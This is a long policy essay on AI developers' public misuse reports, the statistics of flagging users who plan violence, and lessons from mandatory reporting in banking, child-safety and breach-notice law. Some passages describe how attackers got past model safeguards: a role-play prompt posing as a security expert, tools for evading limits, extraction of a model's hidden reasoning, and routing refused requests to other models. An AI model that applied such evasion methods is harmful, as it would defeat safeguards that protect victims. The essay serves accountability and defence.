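| OpenAI, February | How scams and propaganda campaigns worked, and what ChatGPT did for them | Victims' personal details; independent confirmation of the scammers' earnings |
| OpenAI, August | The front organisation's name, its methods and its small audience | The account holders' names |
| Anthropic, September | Attackers' aliases, network addresses and web domains, and some failures of its own safeguards | The names of companies that ShinyHunters affiliates robbed; institutions and countries in the biology cases |
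| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May | Attacker groups, some compromised software projects, malicious programs, tools for evading limits, and a prompt one group used | The names of some other targets, such as the Japanese technology firm |

Microsoft's reports are partly about criminals who do not depend on its models. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) linked one phishing service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023 and named the group behind it Storm-1747. *AI as tradecraft* (2026) said Microsoft had disrupted thousands of accounts connected with fraudulent IT workers. Such totals show the size of a problem, but an employer can't tell from them whether it has hired one of the workers.

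Companies' labels for hacking groups are more useful when they are matched to one another. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked banned ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. A defender who knew either firm's work could see how the same hackers used AI.

The companies' public reports largely leave out planned shootings. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to the copying of its models, but not violence by individuals. The cases in OpenAI's February report involve scams, propaganda and the targeting of American officials and analysts. So the public learns very little about how companies handle users like Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may change this.

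### Why publish at all

Public reports let outsiders judge the developer. Anthropic admitted that after it banned the accounts behind the covert biology platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days. It also disclosed that Claude had written much of the code that sent refused requests to other models. No outsider could have learned either fact independently, and the operator's quick return is good evidence that bans are a weak defence against a determined group.

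Publication can also bring information back to the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. The project's researchers had already traced the radio station involved to Wagner, and they helped confirm who was running the operation. They had no access to the prompts Anthropic could see, but they could see the broadcasts, and Anthropic had lost track of the material once it left Claude.

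However, a selection of interesting cases cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel rather than typical. To hold a company to account, the public would also need regular figures on how many serious cases it found, how long the misuse had gone on, and how often it warned the victims.

### Teaching methods to other attackers

The most serious objection is that a report can show the next attacker what to do. Google published a prompt in which hackers told the model to pose as a security expert, and listed tools that help people open accounts in bulk or hide who is using them. Anthropic explained how some Chinese AI companies extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, while saying it was still introducing new defences against the technique.

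Much of this was already public. The tools Google listed include projects that anyone can download from the code-sharing site GitHub, and several of the hackers in Anthropic's report used attack software that is also freely available. Defenders are less likely than attackers to look for such things, so a summary probably helps them more. But this is a weaker reason to publish a trick that only the developer and one attacker know. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and AI developers should apply the same rule to flaws in their own safeguards.

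Biology needs more caution because the human immune system can't be patched like software. Anthropic said it was withholding the institutions, countries, and specific agents and techniques in its biology cases. It did name chikungunya and avian influenza, so by "specific agents" it may have meant the exact strains. The name of a virus is enough for a reader to understand the problem, and nobody outside government or a specialist laboratory needs to know which mutations the researchers had in mind.

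### Publicity for attackers and for the company

Reports may also give attackers the attention they want. Extortionists benefit when victims believe they are dangerous, and a propaganda campaign that almost nobody saw can reach more people through the report that exposes it. Developers can limit this by using dull internal labels and stating how small the audience was. Anthropic does both, although it also publishes hackers' aliases and names ShinyHunters. Defenders need the aliases to search for the hackers elsewhere. They would gain much less from the name of a would-be mass killer, who might want the fame.

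Some of the reports are also marketing. Google's May report promotes its tools for finding and fixing software flaws. Both that report and the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) invite readers to "Get a Demo". Anthropic's report says that, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse involved its most advanced models. That may well be true, but a company selling those models would also like customers to hear it.

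A company's interests can also affect what it chooses to report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed accounts, probably run from China, that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It also described a network spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI needs data centres, and the report could lead readers to suspect that ordinary opponents of them are working for China. However, OpenAI called the debate legitimate and found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts.

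The findings may still be true, and readers can check them more easily if a report includes network addresses, links to posts, or another company's independent work. Anthropic's account of the Russian group, for instance, refers to a Microsoft report on the same method of attacking hotel guests. A fixed set of yearly figures would help limit selective reporting, because a company would have to publish them even when they were embarrassing.

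### A worked example

Suppose that on 3 March a developer's software flags a key belonging to Fenwick Scheduling, an invented company that sells appointment software. Someone is using the key to direct a model through the network of Harbour Dental, an invented chain of clinics. The logs contain a working password, a new administrator account and part of a patient database. The investigators think that a thief has Fenwick's key. They could send Harbour this notice:

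> We believe an intruder used our AI model to enter your network between 01:10 and 04:40 UTC on 3 March. The intruder signed in to your records server with the account "svc-backup", copied at least part of your patient database, created an administrator account called "helpdesk2" and changed your latest backup. We recommend checking that backup before you restore anything from it. We have blocked the key the intruder used to reach our model, but the intruder may still have access to your network. We do not know who it is, and we may not have seen everything. We have attached a list of network addresses. You can confirm that this message is genuine by calling the number on our website.

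In the United States, the 2015 information-sharing Act would probably let the developer send all of this while the Act is in force, because its definition of a threat indicator includes a description of stolen information. The other audiences would receive much less.

| Audience | What they would learn | What the developer would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Dental | The notice above | Fenwick's name, other victims, how the intruder got past the model's safeguards |
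| Fenwick Scheduling | When and from where someone misused its key, that the key no longer works, and that it may have had a breach | Harbour's name and any patient data |
| The intruder | Only that the key has stopped working | What the investigators know |
| Harbour's patients | From Harbour, which data the intruder took and how to protect themselves | The developer would not contact them |
| The public, later | That an intruder used a stolen key and an AI model to rob a healthcare company, how long detection took, and which safeguard failed | Both companies' names unless they had already come forward, and the prompts |

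The developer should contact Harbour first. The investigators may be wrong about the theft, and someone at Fenwick may have carried out the attack, but the notice to Harbour would be the same whoever was using the key.

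## Whether a company can tell a planned attack from talk

A warning to a breached company is useful even if the developer is wrong about who broke in, but a police report about a user is much less likely to help anyone if the user never meant to hurt people. Supporters of a legal duty to warn point to attackers whose chats look damning in hindsight, while civil libertarians worry about everyone else who writes similar things. They disagree first of all about how often a company could tell which users were planning an attack.

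### Why most alarms would be false

Very few of a popular chatbot's users are planning an attack, so even an extremely accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company can choose between a sensitive system and a strict one.

| | Sensitive system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Planners it catches | 90 | 30 |
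| Planners it misses | 10 | 70 |
| Innocent users it wrongly flags | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False positives | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 23% |

The sensitive system correctly clears 99.999% of innocent users, but more than 99 in every 100 users it flags would still be innocent, because there are ten million innocent users for each planner. Inferring from the 99.999% figure alone that a flagged user is almost certainly guilty would be a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The strict system's flags are right far more often, but it misses most of the attackers.

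The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the flag by the likelihood ratio, the share of planners the system flags divided by the share of innocent users it flags. For the sensitive system, this ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.00001, or 90,000. The odds that a random user is a planner are 1 to 10 million, so after a flag they are 90,000 to 10 million, a probability of slightly under 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, a system would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million.

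*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this rule to the tools that American courts use to assess more than a million defendants a year before trial. In most places, 2 to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before their trial. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and published evidence suggests that current tools reach only about 2 to 6. Adjusting the scores to match observed rates doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged. The limit also applies to human judgement.

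Before calling the police, companies have people read the flagged conversations, which should remove many mistakes. Suppose the reviewers in the example refer 90% of the planners the sensitive system caught and 15% of the innocent users it flagged, a likelihood ratio of 6, which is the top of Pollanen's range. They would report 81 planners and 1,500 innocent people, so about 5% of their reports would be correct. Real reviewers may do much better, since they read what the user wrote, while many court tools count things like past arrests. But the innocent users who reach a reviewer are those whose chats look most like a plan, so they are the hardest to clear.

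Reporting can be worthwhile even when few reports identify a real planner. With the sensitive system alone, the police would have to investigate about 112 people for each planner. Many people would accept 112 discreet checks of gun records to prevent a massacre, though few judges would lock up 112 people to prevent one crime. The number of tolerable mistakes therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a report, since a visit from armed officers can seriously harm an innocent person.

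### How often attackers disclose their plans

A company can only catch attackers who reveal something to its model. Researchers call it "leakage" when someone tells a third party that they intend to do harm. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, used public records to study 170 people who carried out American mass shootings between 1966 and 2019, each of which killed at least four people. They found leakage by 79 of the attackers (46.5%). Only 35 of those 79, about a fifth of the whole sample, had threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had threatened violence more generally.

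Young attackers were much more likely to leak. Of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under, 18 (86%) leaked, compared with 41% of older shooters. Of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school, 12 leaked. The earlier studies that Peterson and colleagues summarise used smaller samples and mostly found higher rates of leakage, from 58% of 115 public mass shooters to 87% of the attackers in the 15 deadliest shootings from 1998 to 2018.

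The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020, including stabbings and vehicle attacks, that each harmed at least three people. Of the 180 attackers, 119 had communicated something threatening or otherwise concerning, and 76 had threatened to harm someone. Only 41 had threatened their eventual target, and of those, 16 said where they would attack and 14 said when.

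The agency concludes that people should not wait for a threat that names a target, place and time. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting such details in a chat. The timing of attackers' communications also makes "imminent" a difficult test to apply. For 65 of the 119 attackers, someone noticed the first concerning communication more than two years before the attack, and 44 made their most recent one on the day of the attack. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the Pittsburgh gunman, found that his only disclosure of intent was a social media post about a minute before he began.

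Companies may see more than these figures suggest. Only ten of the shooters whom Peterson and colleagues studied leaked online, but the sample ends before ChatGPT existed. An attacker who would never warn a colleague might still ask a chatbot which gun to buy, because he wants the answer. Leakage was also more common among shooters who had been suicidal or had received counselling, which led the researchers to see it as a cry for help. Someone seeking help could well confide in a chatbot. However, the researchers warn that an inappropriate response to leakage will discourage it in future.

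These studies start with attackers and look back, so they can't show how many people say similar things and never attack anyone. A company starts with the people who talk and has to work out which of them are planning an attack. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that many people share the experiences and behaviour of mass shooters, but only a tiny fraction of them carry out a shooting.

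No AI company appears to have published how many users talk about attacking others, but OpenAI has given a figure for suicide. In any week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). That was about 1.2 million people. If conversations about killing someone else were a hundred times rarer, which is only a guess, they would still involve about 12,000 people a week.

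There is better evidence that reports from people can stop attacks. In earlier research on averted school attacks, the U.S. Secret Service found that 82% of the plots were discovered because someone reported concerning communications. A classmate usually has more information than a reviewer at OpenAI, but reading about a plan can be enough to help prevent it.

### How well professionals predict violence

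Specialists who assess the risk of violence are often wrong, even though they have far more information than a chat reviewer. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues of tools for assessing this risk. A median of 41% of the people judged high risk went on to commit violence. Low-risk judgements were right more than 90% of the time, partly because most people in any group are not violent.

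Violence is harder to predict where it is rarer. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* used data on 13,806 discharged patients to develop a quick screening tool based on sex, age, past convictions, and alcohol and drug abuse. Only 1% of the people the tool flagged were convicted of violence within a year. It was much better at ruling people out, since only 6 of the 2,359 patients who scored below the threshold were convicted in that time.

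A stronger tool, OxMIV, estimates the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. It flagged 62% of those who went on to offend and cleared 94% of those who didn't, but only 11% of the people it flagged went on to offend, according to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*. With the same accuracy among the billion invented users, it would catch 62 planners and wrongly flag about 60 million people. OxMIV wasn't designed for this, and a reviewer who reads a detailed plan has much better evidence. But a method's accuracy in a clinic is a poor guide to how it would work on a whole population. Researchers have tested most violence tools on offenders and forensic patients and paid less attention to the general public, as *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes.

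Tools for assessing violent extremists are closer to what a company needs, because they are used on people who may be planning an attack. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six such tools, covering 1,106 people. In every study that compared scores with violence, the outcome was already known at the time of the assessment, so none tested whether a tool could predict an attack. Scores from one tool, TRAP-18, matched known outcomes fairly well, but the results varied a lot between studies.

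The review also looked at whether two assessors reach the same conclusion about the same person. It reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 if assessors agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings, but in one of the two studies of ordinary practice it was as low as 0.47 for some items. Reviewers at AI companies may disagree too, as OpenAI's staff did over Van Rootselaar's chats, but OpenAI hasn't published how often its reviewers agree.

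Many threat assessors would answer that they aren't trying to predict attacks. The U.S. Secret Service says the behaviours it describes "cannot be used to predict violence". Its method is to find people who may pose a risk, learn more about them and intervene, often with the help of relatives, social services or mental health staff. An intervention can be worthwhile even if the person would never have attacked anyone. This is a good defence of threat assessment, but it supports referrals by AI companies only if the police respond in a similar way. It is much less convincing if they usually make an arrest.

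Some supporters of a legal duty would leave the judgement to the police, who can check for guns, earlier threats and past arrests. Those checks should make the judgement considerably more accurate. But Pollanen points out that if the police watch one community more closely than another, its harmless residents will collect more arrests and other marks on their records, which makes those records less useful for telling dangerous people from harmless ones. In his simplified model, predictions are less accurate for the heavily policed group even when both groups commit violence at the same rate. An officer who receives a chat log and then finds an old arrest should take this into account.

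### Tests of AI systems

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI system, or a company's reviewers, can distinguish users who later attacked someone from users who only talked about it. Several 2026 studies test parts of the problem.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* sets out rules for labelling messages in which a user expresses violent intent. The label covers threats, planning details, named targets and requests for methods, but excludes fiction, roleplay, metaphor and past intentions. The rules are sensible for research, but a company applying them would have to know whether a story was really fiction, and Van Rootselaar reportedly called hers hypothetical. The label also covers much more than planned attacks. It includes spanking a child, and one example of a message that qualifies is a single angry sentence about unnamed people dying.

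*SITO (2026)* tested a commercial service that screens text for harm on harmless examples chosen to be difficult. The service wrongly flagged 1.3% of the English ones. But if one text in a hundred were harmful, only 18 to 36% of its flags would be right in three of the six categories: bullying, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and recruiting people to move stolen money. The service flagged no harmless English texts in the other three categories, but each had fewer than 120 examples, so the true error rate could be as high as 3.2%.

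None of the three categories with errors was planned violence, but the sample size problem applies there too. To show that it wrongly flags no more than one user in 100,000, a company would have to test more than 300,000 innocent users without a mistake. Because nearly all its users are innocent, it could roughly estimate this rate from the share of its own users it flags, but it can't count the planners it fails to notice.

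Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect conversations that could harm the user psychologically. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, they argue that nobody can monitor this harm directly, because it depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. They therefore looked for eight kinds of risky behaviour in the AI's replies, rather than trying to judge what the user was thinking. On examples that people had labelled, about 86% of their best system's flags were right on average, and it found about 76% of the risky replies.

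Those results are far better than anyone should expect for predicting attacks, partly because the system only has to judge text it can see. A developer could similarly check whether its model gave tactical advice for violence. It could then report that failure to a regulator with some confidence, even if it did not know whether the user meant to act.

OpenAI reported that, in tests of its GPT-5.5 Instant model, ChatGPT's safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others. That may mean fewer users get dangerous help, but the figure doesn't measure how often the company would be right to call the police.

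### Why intrusions are easier to judge

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* gives the example of a DNA match, which may have a likelihood ratio of around a trillion. Even if the odds that a particular person committed the crime start at one in a million, a match means that person is almost certainly the source. Mass screening uses much weaker signals, so its false positives far outnumber its true positives.

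The log of a network intrusion can come close to the DNA case. If it contains a hospital's patient records and a password that worked, hardly any ordinary user could have produced it by accident. The main innocent explanation is that the hospital hired someone to test its defences, and the developer can check this by asking the hospital. The user's word isn't enough, because the hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 claimed to be testers of this kind. The developer can and should also confirm the breach itself, because a model's report that a password worked can be false.

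The evidence is weaker if a hacker only asks the model for code and runs it elsewhere. Security researchers write much of the same code, so the AI company has to guess what the user intends to do with it.

Violent talk rarely includes a fact that a company can check for itself. If a user claims to have bought a rifle, the police may be able to find out whether that's true, but OpenAI usually can't. Even experienced investigators may still be unsure after researching a user's other accounts. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, said that his team is "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard", according to The Star. He takes this as a reason to act on a threat even when the user may not be serious. Someone more worried about mistaken reports could take it as a reason not to act.

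Whether a weapons question is a warning sign depends largely on how many innocent people would ask the same thing. Any one of the questions Livelsberger asked before the Las Vegas explosion could have come from thousands of hobbyists, so only the combination was much of a warning. Far fewer people ask for detailed help in making a virus spread more easily, so a company could have a specialist review each case. But most of those people are probably scientists. An employer can confirm that a user works in a laboratory, although that doesn't prove the user's intentions are good.

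A single accuracy figure for "misuse" would be misleading. A developer could be right about nearly every intrusion it reports and wrong about most threats of violence, and the police would learn very little about either from the average.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the outcomes of both the cases that companies referred to the police and the cases they reviewed but didn't refer. Someone independent of the companies, such as a regulator or a university team with access to police records, would have to choose the sample and check what happened. They would need to follow users for several years, since the first warning signs often appear more than two years before an attack.

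Researchers would need to study the cases a company closed as well as those it referred. If 5% of referred users turned out to have a serious plan, that figure would mean much more alongside the rate among users whose cases were closed. Cases just below the referral threshold would be especially useful, because they would show what the company might gain by lowering it. To find planners whom the software never flagged, researchers could start with known attackers and ask each company to check whether they had accounts, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion.

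A referral can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or bothered someone harmless. Researchers could partly address this problem by recording what the officers found, such as a weapon, a written plan or a ticket to the target's city, but they would need those findings from the police, who don't always tell a company what became of its report. Running an experiment in which credible threats were ignored at random would be unethical.

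Companies could run a smaller test much sooner. They could mix known attackers' chats with chats containing fiction, angry venting and academic research, remove the names, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer. The number of attackers would be small, and reviewers might recognise the famous cases, but the test would at least show how often they would refer a harmless user, such as a novelist. If two reviewers judged each chat separately, it would also show how much a referral depends on who reads the chat.

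Other fields have long lacked this kind of evidence. In *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017) noted that there were more than 200 structured tools for assessing violence but little reliable, unbiased data on their accuracy. They wanted better data partly so that people would not rely too heavily on the scores. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the public should know the false positive rates of systems that screen travellers, and that the makers should explain those rates to the organisations using the systems.

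Pollanen recommends that risk reports to courts state their uncertainty in plain language. An AI company could do the same in each referral to the police by stating how many similar referrals had led officers to a real plan. An officer who knew that 1 in 20 had done so might still visit the user that evening, but would probably approach the user differently.

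## What mandatory reporting has achieved in other fields

Some American companies already have to report on their customers. Online services have had to report child sexual abuse material since 1998, and banks began reporting suspicious transactions in the same decade. Many states require therapists to act on a patient's threats, and every state requires businesses to notify people whose data is stolen. Researchers have studied each of these duties but have rarely been able to measure how much harm it prevented.

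### Child sexual abuse material

Online services send their reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent over three-quarters of the total.

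OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child exploitation in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, it referred just over 200 users to the police on its own initiative, so its monthly rate of child exploitation reports was roughly 300 times higher. The legal duty to report child exploitation explains part of the difference. Software can also recognise a known abuse image far more easily than a planned attack.

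In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens to the reports. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff of online platforms, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. They found two estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest, 5% from testimony to Congress and 7.6% from a police officer. They also cite a police estimate that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in one state led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images.

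These percentages partly reflect how many reports the police have time to investigate. A single detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year, and working out which police force should handle one can take several subpoenas. Officers also can't tell which reports matter. Reports about two people who each uploaded one image will look the same even if one of them is abusing a child. One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Some of the reports that didn't lead to an arrest might have done so if anyone had followed them up.

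Many reports are also incomplete or pointless. Companies leave out the uploader's IP address or fail to mark an image as a widely shared meme, and an officer then spends several minutes closing each case. Platforms have a strong reason to report doubtful cases. If a company finds an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17, reporting it takes very little effort, while wrongly failing to report it could have brought a fine of $300,000 at the time. An employee of a platform that had recently started reporting told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked whether that was right.

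The study relies on interviews, so it can't show how many of the neglected reports would have uncovered abuse. Only about a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to take part, and the platforms that participated were making at least some effort to find the material.

### Changes since the Stanford study

The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, raised the fines, and made companies keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. Reports of trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call*. Trafficking can hardly have grown tenfold in a year, so most of the increase must come from companies reporting more of it.

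NCMEC thinks the new figures are closer to the true scale of the crime. But it also found problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on enticement and trafficking, many of which the police could not pursue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC passed on about 53,000 reports as urgent in 2025, down from 63,892 in 2023. Total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let companies bundle reports of the same viral image, as the advocacy group Fight the New Drug notes. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much abuse occurs or how well reporting works.

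A reporting system can produce mostly false reports. Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2025, and none gave a location or a suspect. People at Amazon later checked them and found that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon has since retracted the mistaken reports and now has a person confirm what its software finds on the public web before filing a report.

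Amazon was one of eight companies that Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, began investigating in April 2026. By August, NCMEC said all eight had significantly improved their reports. The committee has an interest in crediting its chairman's inquiry, and nobody has shown that the better reports led to more arrests. But the companies had been legally required to report for years, and several fixed basic faults only after someone examined their reports and named them publicly.

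### Suspicious bank transactions

An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, when transactions of $5,000 or more appear to involve crime or have no apparent lawful purpose. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 4.8 million of these reports from banks and other businesses, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which businesses must file even if nothing looks suspicious.

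Banks and the government describe the usefulness of suspicious activity reports very differently. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large member banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Greg Baer, speaking for the industry, gave the Senate a looser figure of under 10% (*Testimony of Greg Baer*).

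Both figures miss cases where an investigator reads a report but never contacts the bank. Government users searched FinCEN's data more than 63 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly through their own agencies' systems. FinCEN therefore emphasises how often bank reports turn up in investigations and how satisfied users are. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) criticised the satisfaction surveys because only 2 to 10% of those asked responded between 2018 and 2022.

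| Who produced the estimate | What they found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | A median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry in 2017 | How often investigators used a report without contacting the bank |
| Internal Revenue Service investigators, cited by FinCEN | 11.7% of new criminal investigations began with a report from a bank or other business | What share of all reports started an investigation |
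| FBI, cited by FinCEN | The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to such reports | Whether the reports contributed to the arrests |
| FinCEN's 2025 user survey | 91% of respondents who searched the data found it valuable | Whether people who did not respond would agree |

The banks' and the government's figures can all be true. If each of the FBI's arrests had drawn on ten different suspicious activity reports, the arrests would have used about 60,000 reports, just over 1% of a year's filings. An agency can depend on the database even if nobody opens most of the reports in it. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would lose useful intelligence if the government doubled the dollar thresholds, a change that would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

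No one can calculate the share of reports that helped, because the agencies usually don't record which ones did. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out that FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports are worth filing.

### Why companies report too much

Banks have several reasons to file weak reports. Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told the House of Representatives that examiners judge banks partly by how many alerts they generate and reports they file, and that examiners are not permitted to know which reports helped catch someone. The banks he represented wanted lighter rules, but the incentive he described is real. Penalties are another reason, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion of them in the 2025 fiscal year.

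A company that cares only about its own costs will report a case whenever *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the case is real, *F* is the penalty for failing to report a real case, and *c* is the cost of filing a report. If the penalty is $300,000 and filing costs $30 (an invented figure), the company will report any case with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

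If each baseless report also costs the company an amount *K*, the company will report only if *p* is greater than (*c* + *K*) / (*F* + *K*). If *K* is $1,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 290. So even a small cost for bad reports can remove a lot of them while leaving a strong incentive to report serious cases. A legislator would have to set *K* carefully, because a large amount could make companies hesitate to report a real threat.

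Baer also told the Senate that banks were leaving regions and types of business that regulators considered high risk. An AI company might respond to a strict reporting duty in the same way, by banning people who talk about violent feelings or by refusing to discuss them. This would reduce reports without making anyone safer.

### Therapists' warnings and homicide

American states adopted duties to warn at different times after the *Tarasoff* ruling, and only some made them mandatory. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) uses these differences to estimate the effect on homicide. Its fixed-effects model compares the change in homicide in states that adopted a duty with the change over the same years in states that did not. This controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country equally.

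Edwards found that a mandatory duty increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%, which implies a starting rate of about 8. He attributes the increase to patients avoiding treatment that would have prevented violence because they know a therapist may report them. In an earlier draft, he estimated the increase at 9% and argued that the duty also gives therapists a reason not to see the most dangerous patients. Behar (2010) reposted that draft's abstract in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

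The published result passed Edwards's falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. But a fixed-effects model can't control for something else that changed in a state at about the time the state adopted a duty. Many states adopted one in the 1980s and 1990s, when violence connected with crack cocaine rose and fell at different times in different places. Goodman-Bacon (2021) has since shown that models of this type can also give misleading estimates when a law's effect grows or fades over time, because they use early adopters as a comparison for later ones.

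The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a state with 400 homicides a year, it would mean 20 additional killings, all because someone had avoided treatment or been turned away by a therapist. Most killers were presumably unlikely to see a therapist, so the effect on the rest would have to be very large. Homicide rates also can't show whether any patient left treatment.

The study is still a serious warning. It suggests that a duty to warn could lead to more deaths, and nobody seems to have produced equally direct evidence that such duties prevent deaths. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the proposed mechanism depends on therapy preventing violence, and no one has shown that talking to ChatGPT does. If talking to a chatbot was making a user more dangerous, driving him away could even help, provided he didn't switch to an unmonitored model.

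### Breach notices and identity theft

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of breach-notification laws, found a modest benefit. It compared American states that adopted the laws at different times, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. People who receive a notice can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send one.

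An earlier draft, from 2008, used fewer years of data and found no statistically significant effect, so the result may be fragile. Complaints are also an imperfect measure. A notice may prompt someone to discover and report a fraud they would otherwise have missed, which would make the law look less effective than it was. And a national company that has to notify its customers in California may also notify those in other states, which makes the comparison between states less reliable.

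The later study *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined American data from 2005 to 2017 and similarly found that data breach notification laws slightly reduced identity theft.

This is encouraging for a duty to notify the targets of an AI-assisted intrusion, because they could act on the notice. A hospital that learns an intruder has its passwords can do much more than a customer who learns that someone copied his address months ago. But these studies measured notices to individuals. A developer's warning to a hospital could have a much larger effect, or none if the hospital ignored it.

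### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

Lior and de Mello Barreto worry that companies required to report whatever they find will choose to find less. The American law on child abuse material is a good test of this, because it requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it.

Many companies have searched for the material anyway. Grossman and colleagues record that CyberTipline reports rose from 1.1 million in 2014 to 36.2 million in 2023. Platform staff told them that the business needed to find and remove the material, and some foreign companies report it without any legal obligation. When the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to more crimes, reports of those crimes rose. This increase is only weak evidence about searching, because a company can quickly start reporting what it already sees but may need years to redesign its service.

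Other companies report almost nothing. In 2023 Facebook made 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267. Telegram made none, and the researchers said it was not searching. The duty to report probably did not cause this. Telegram boasted of never having given user data to any government, so it probably would not have searched without the duty either. Apple would have had even less reason to search than it did with the duty.

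The clearest evidence that a duty to report can deter companies from looking for abuse concerns small companies. One turned on a standard tool for detecting abuse images, and within 90 minutes the tool had flagged so much content, including many false positives, that the company's moderators would have needed eight months to review it. A company that has to report what it finds "as soon as reasonably possible" might well decide not to turn on the tool. A small AI developer with two reviewers would be in the same position if it had to report threats of violence.

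It is harder to show that companies design services to avoid inspecting them. WhatsApp's encryption keeps Meta from reading messages, but it also protects users from criminals and governments, and there is no sign that Meta adopted it to escape the reporting duty. WhatsApp still made about 4% of all company reports in 2023, presumably based on user complaints and unencrypted material such as profile pictures.

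According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's AI systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Amazon therefore met its legal duty with a million reports that gave the police no one to investigate. One innocent explanation is that software that scans public web pages may have no customer to identify. But Amazon began sending web addresses and file names after the Senate inquiry, so it could apparently have done so earlier.

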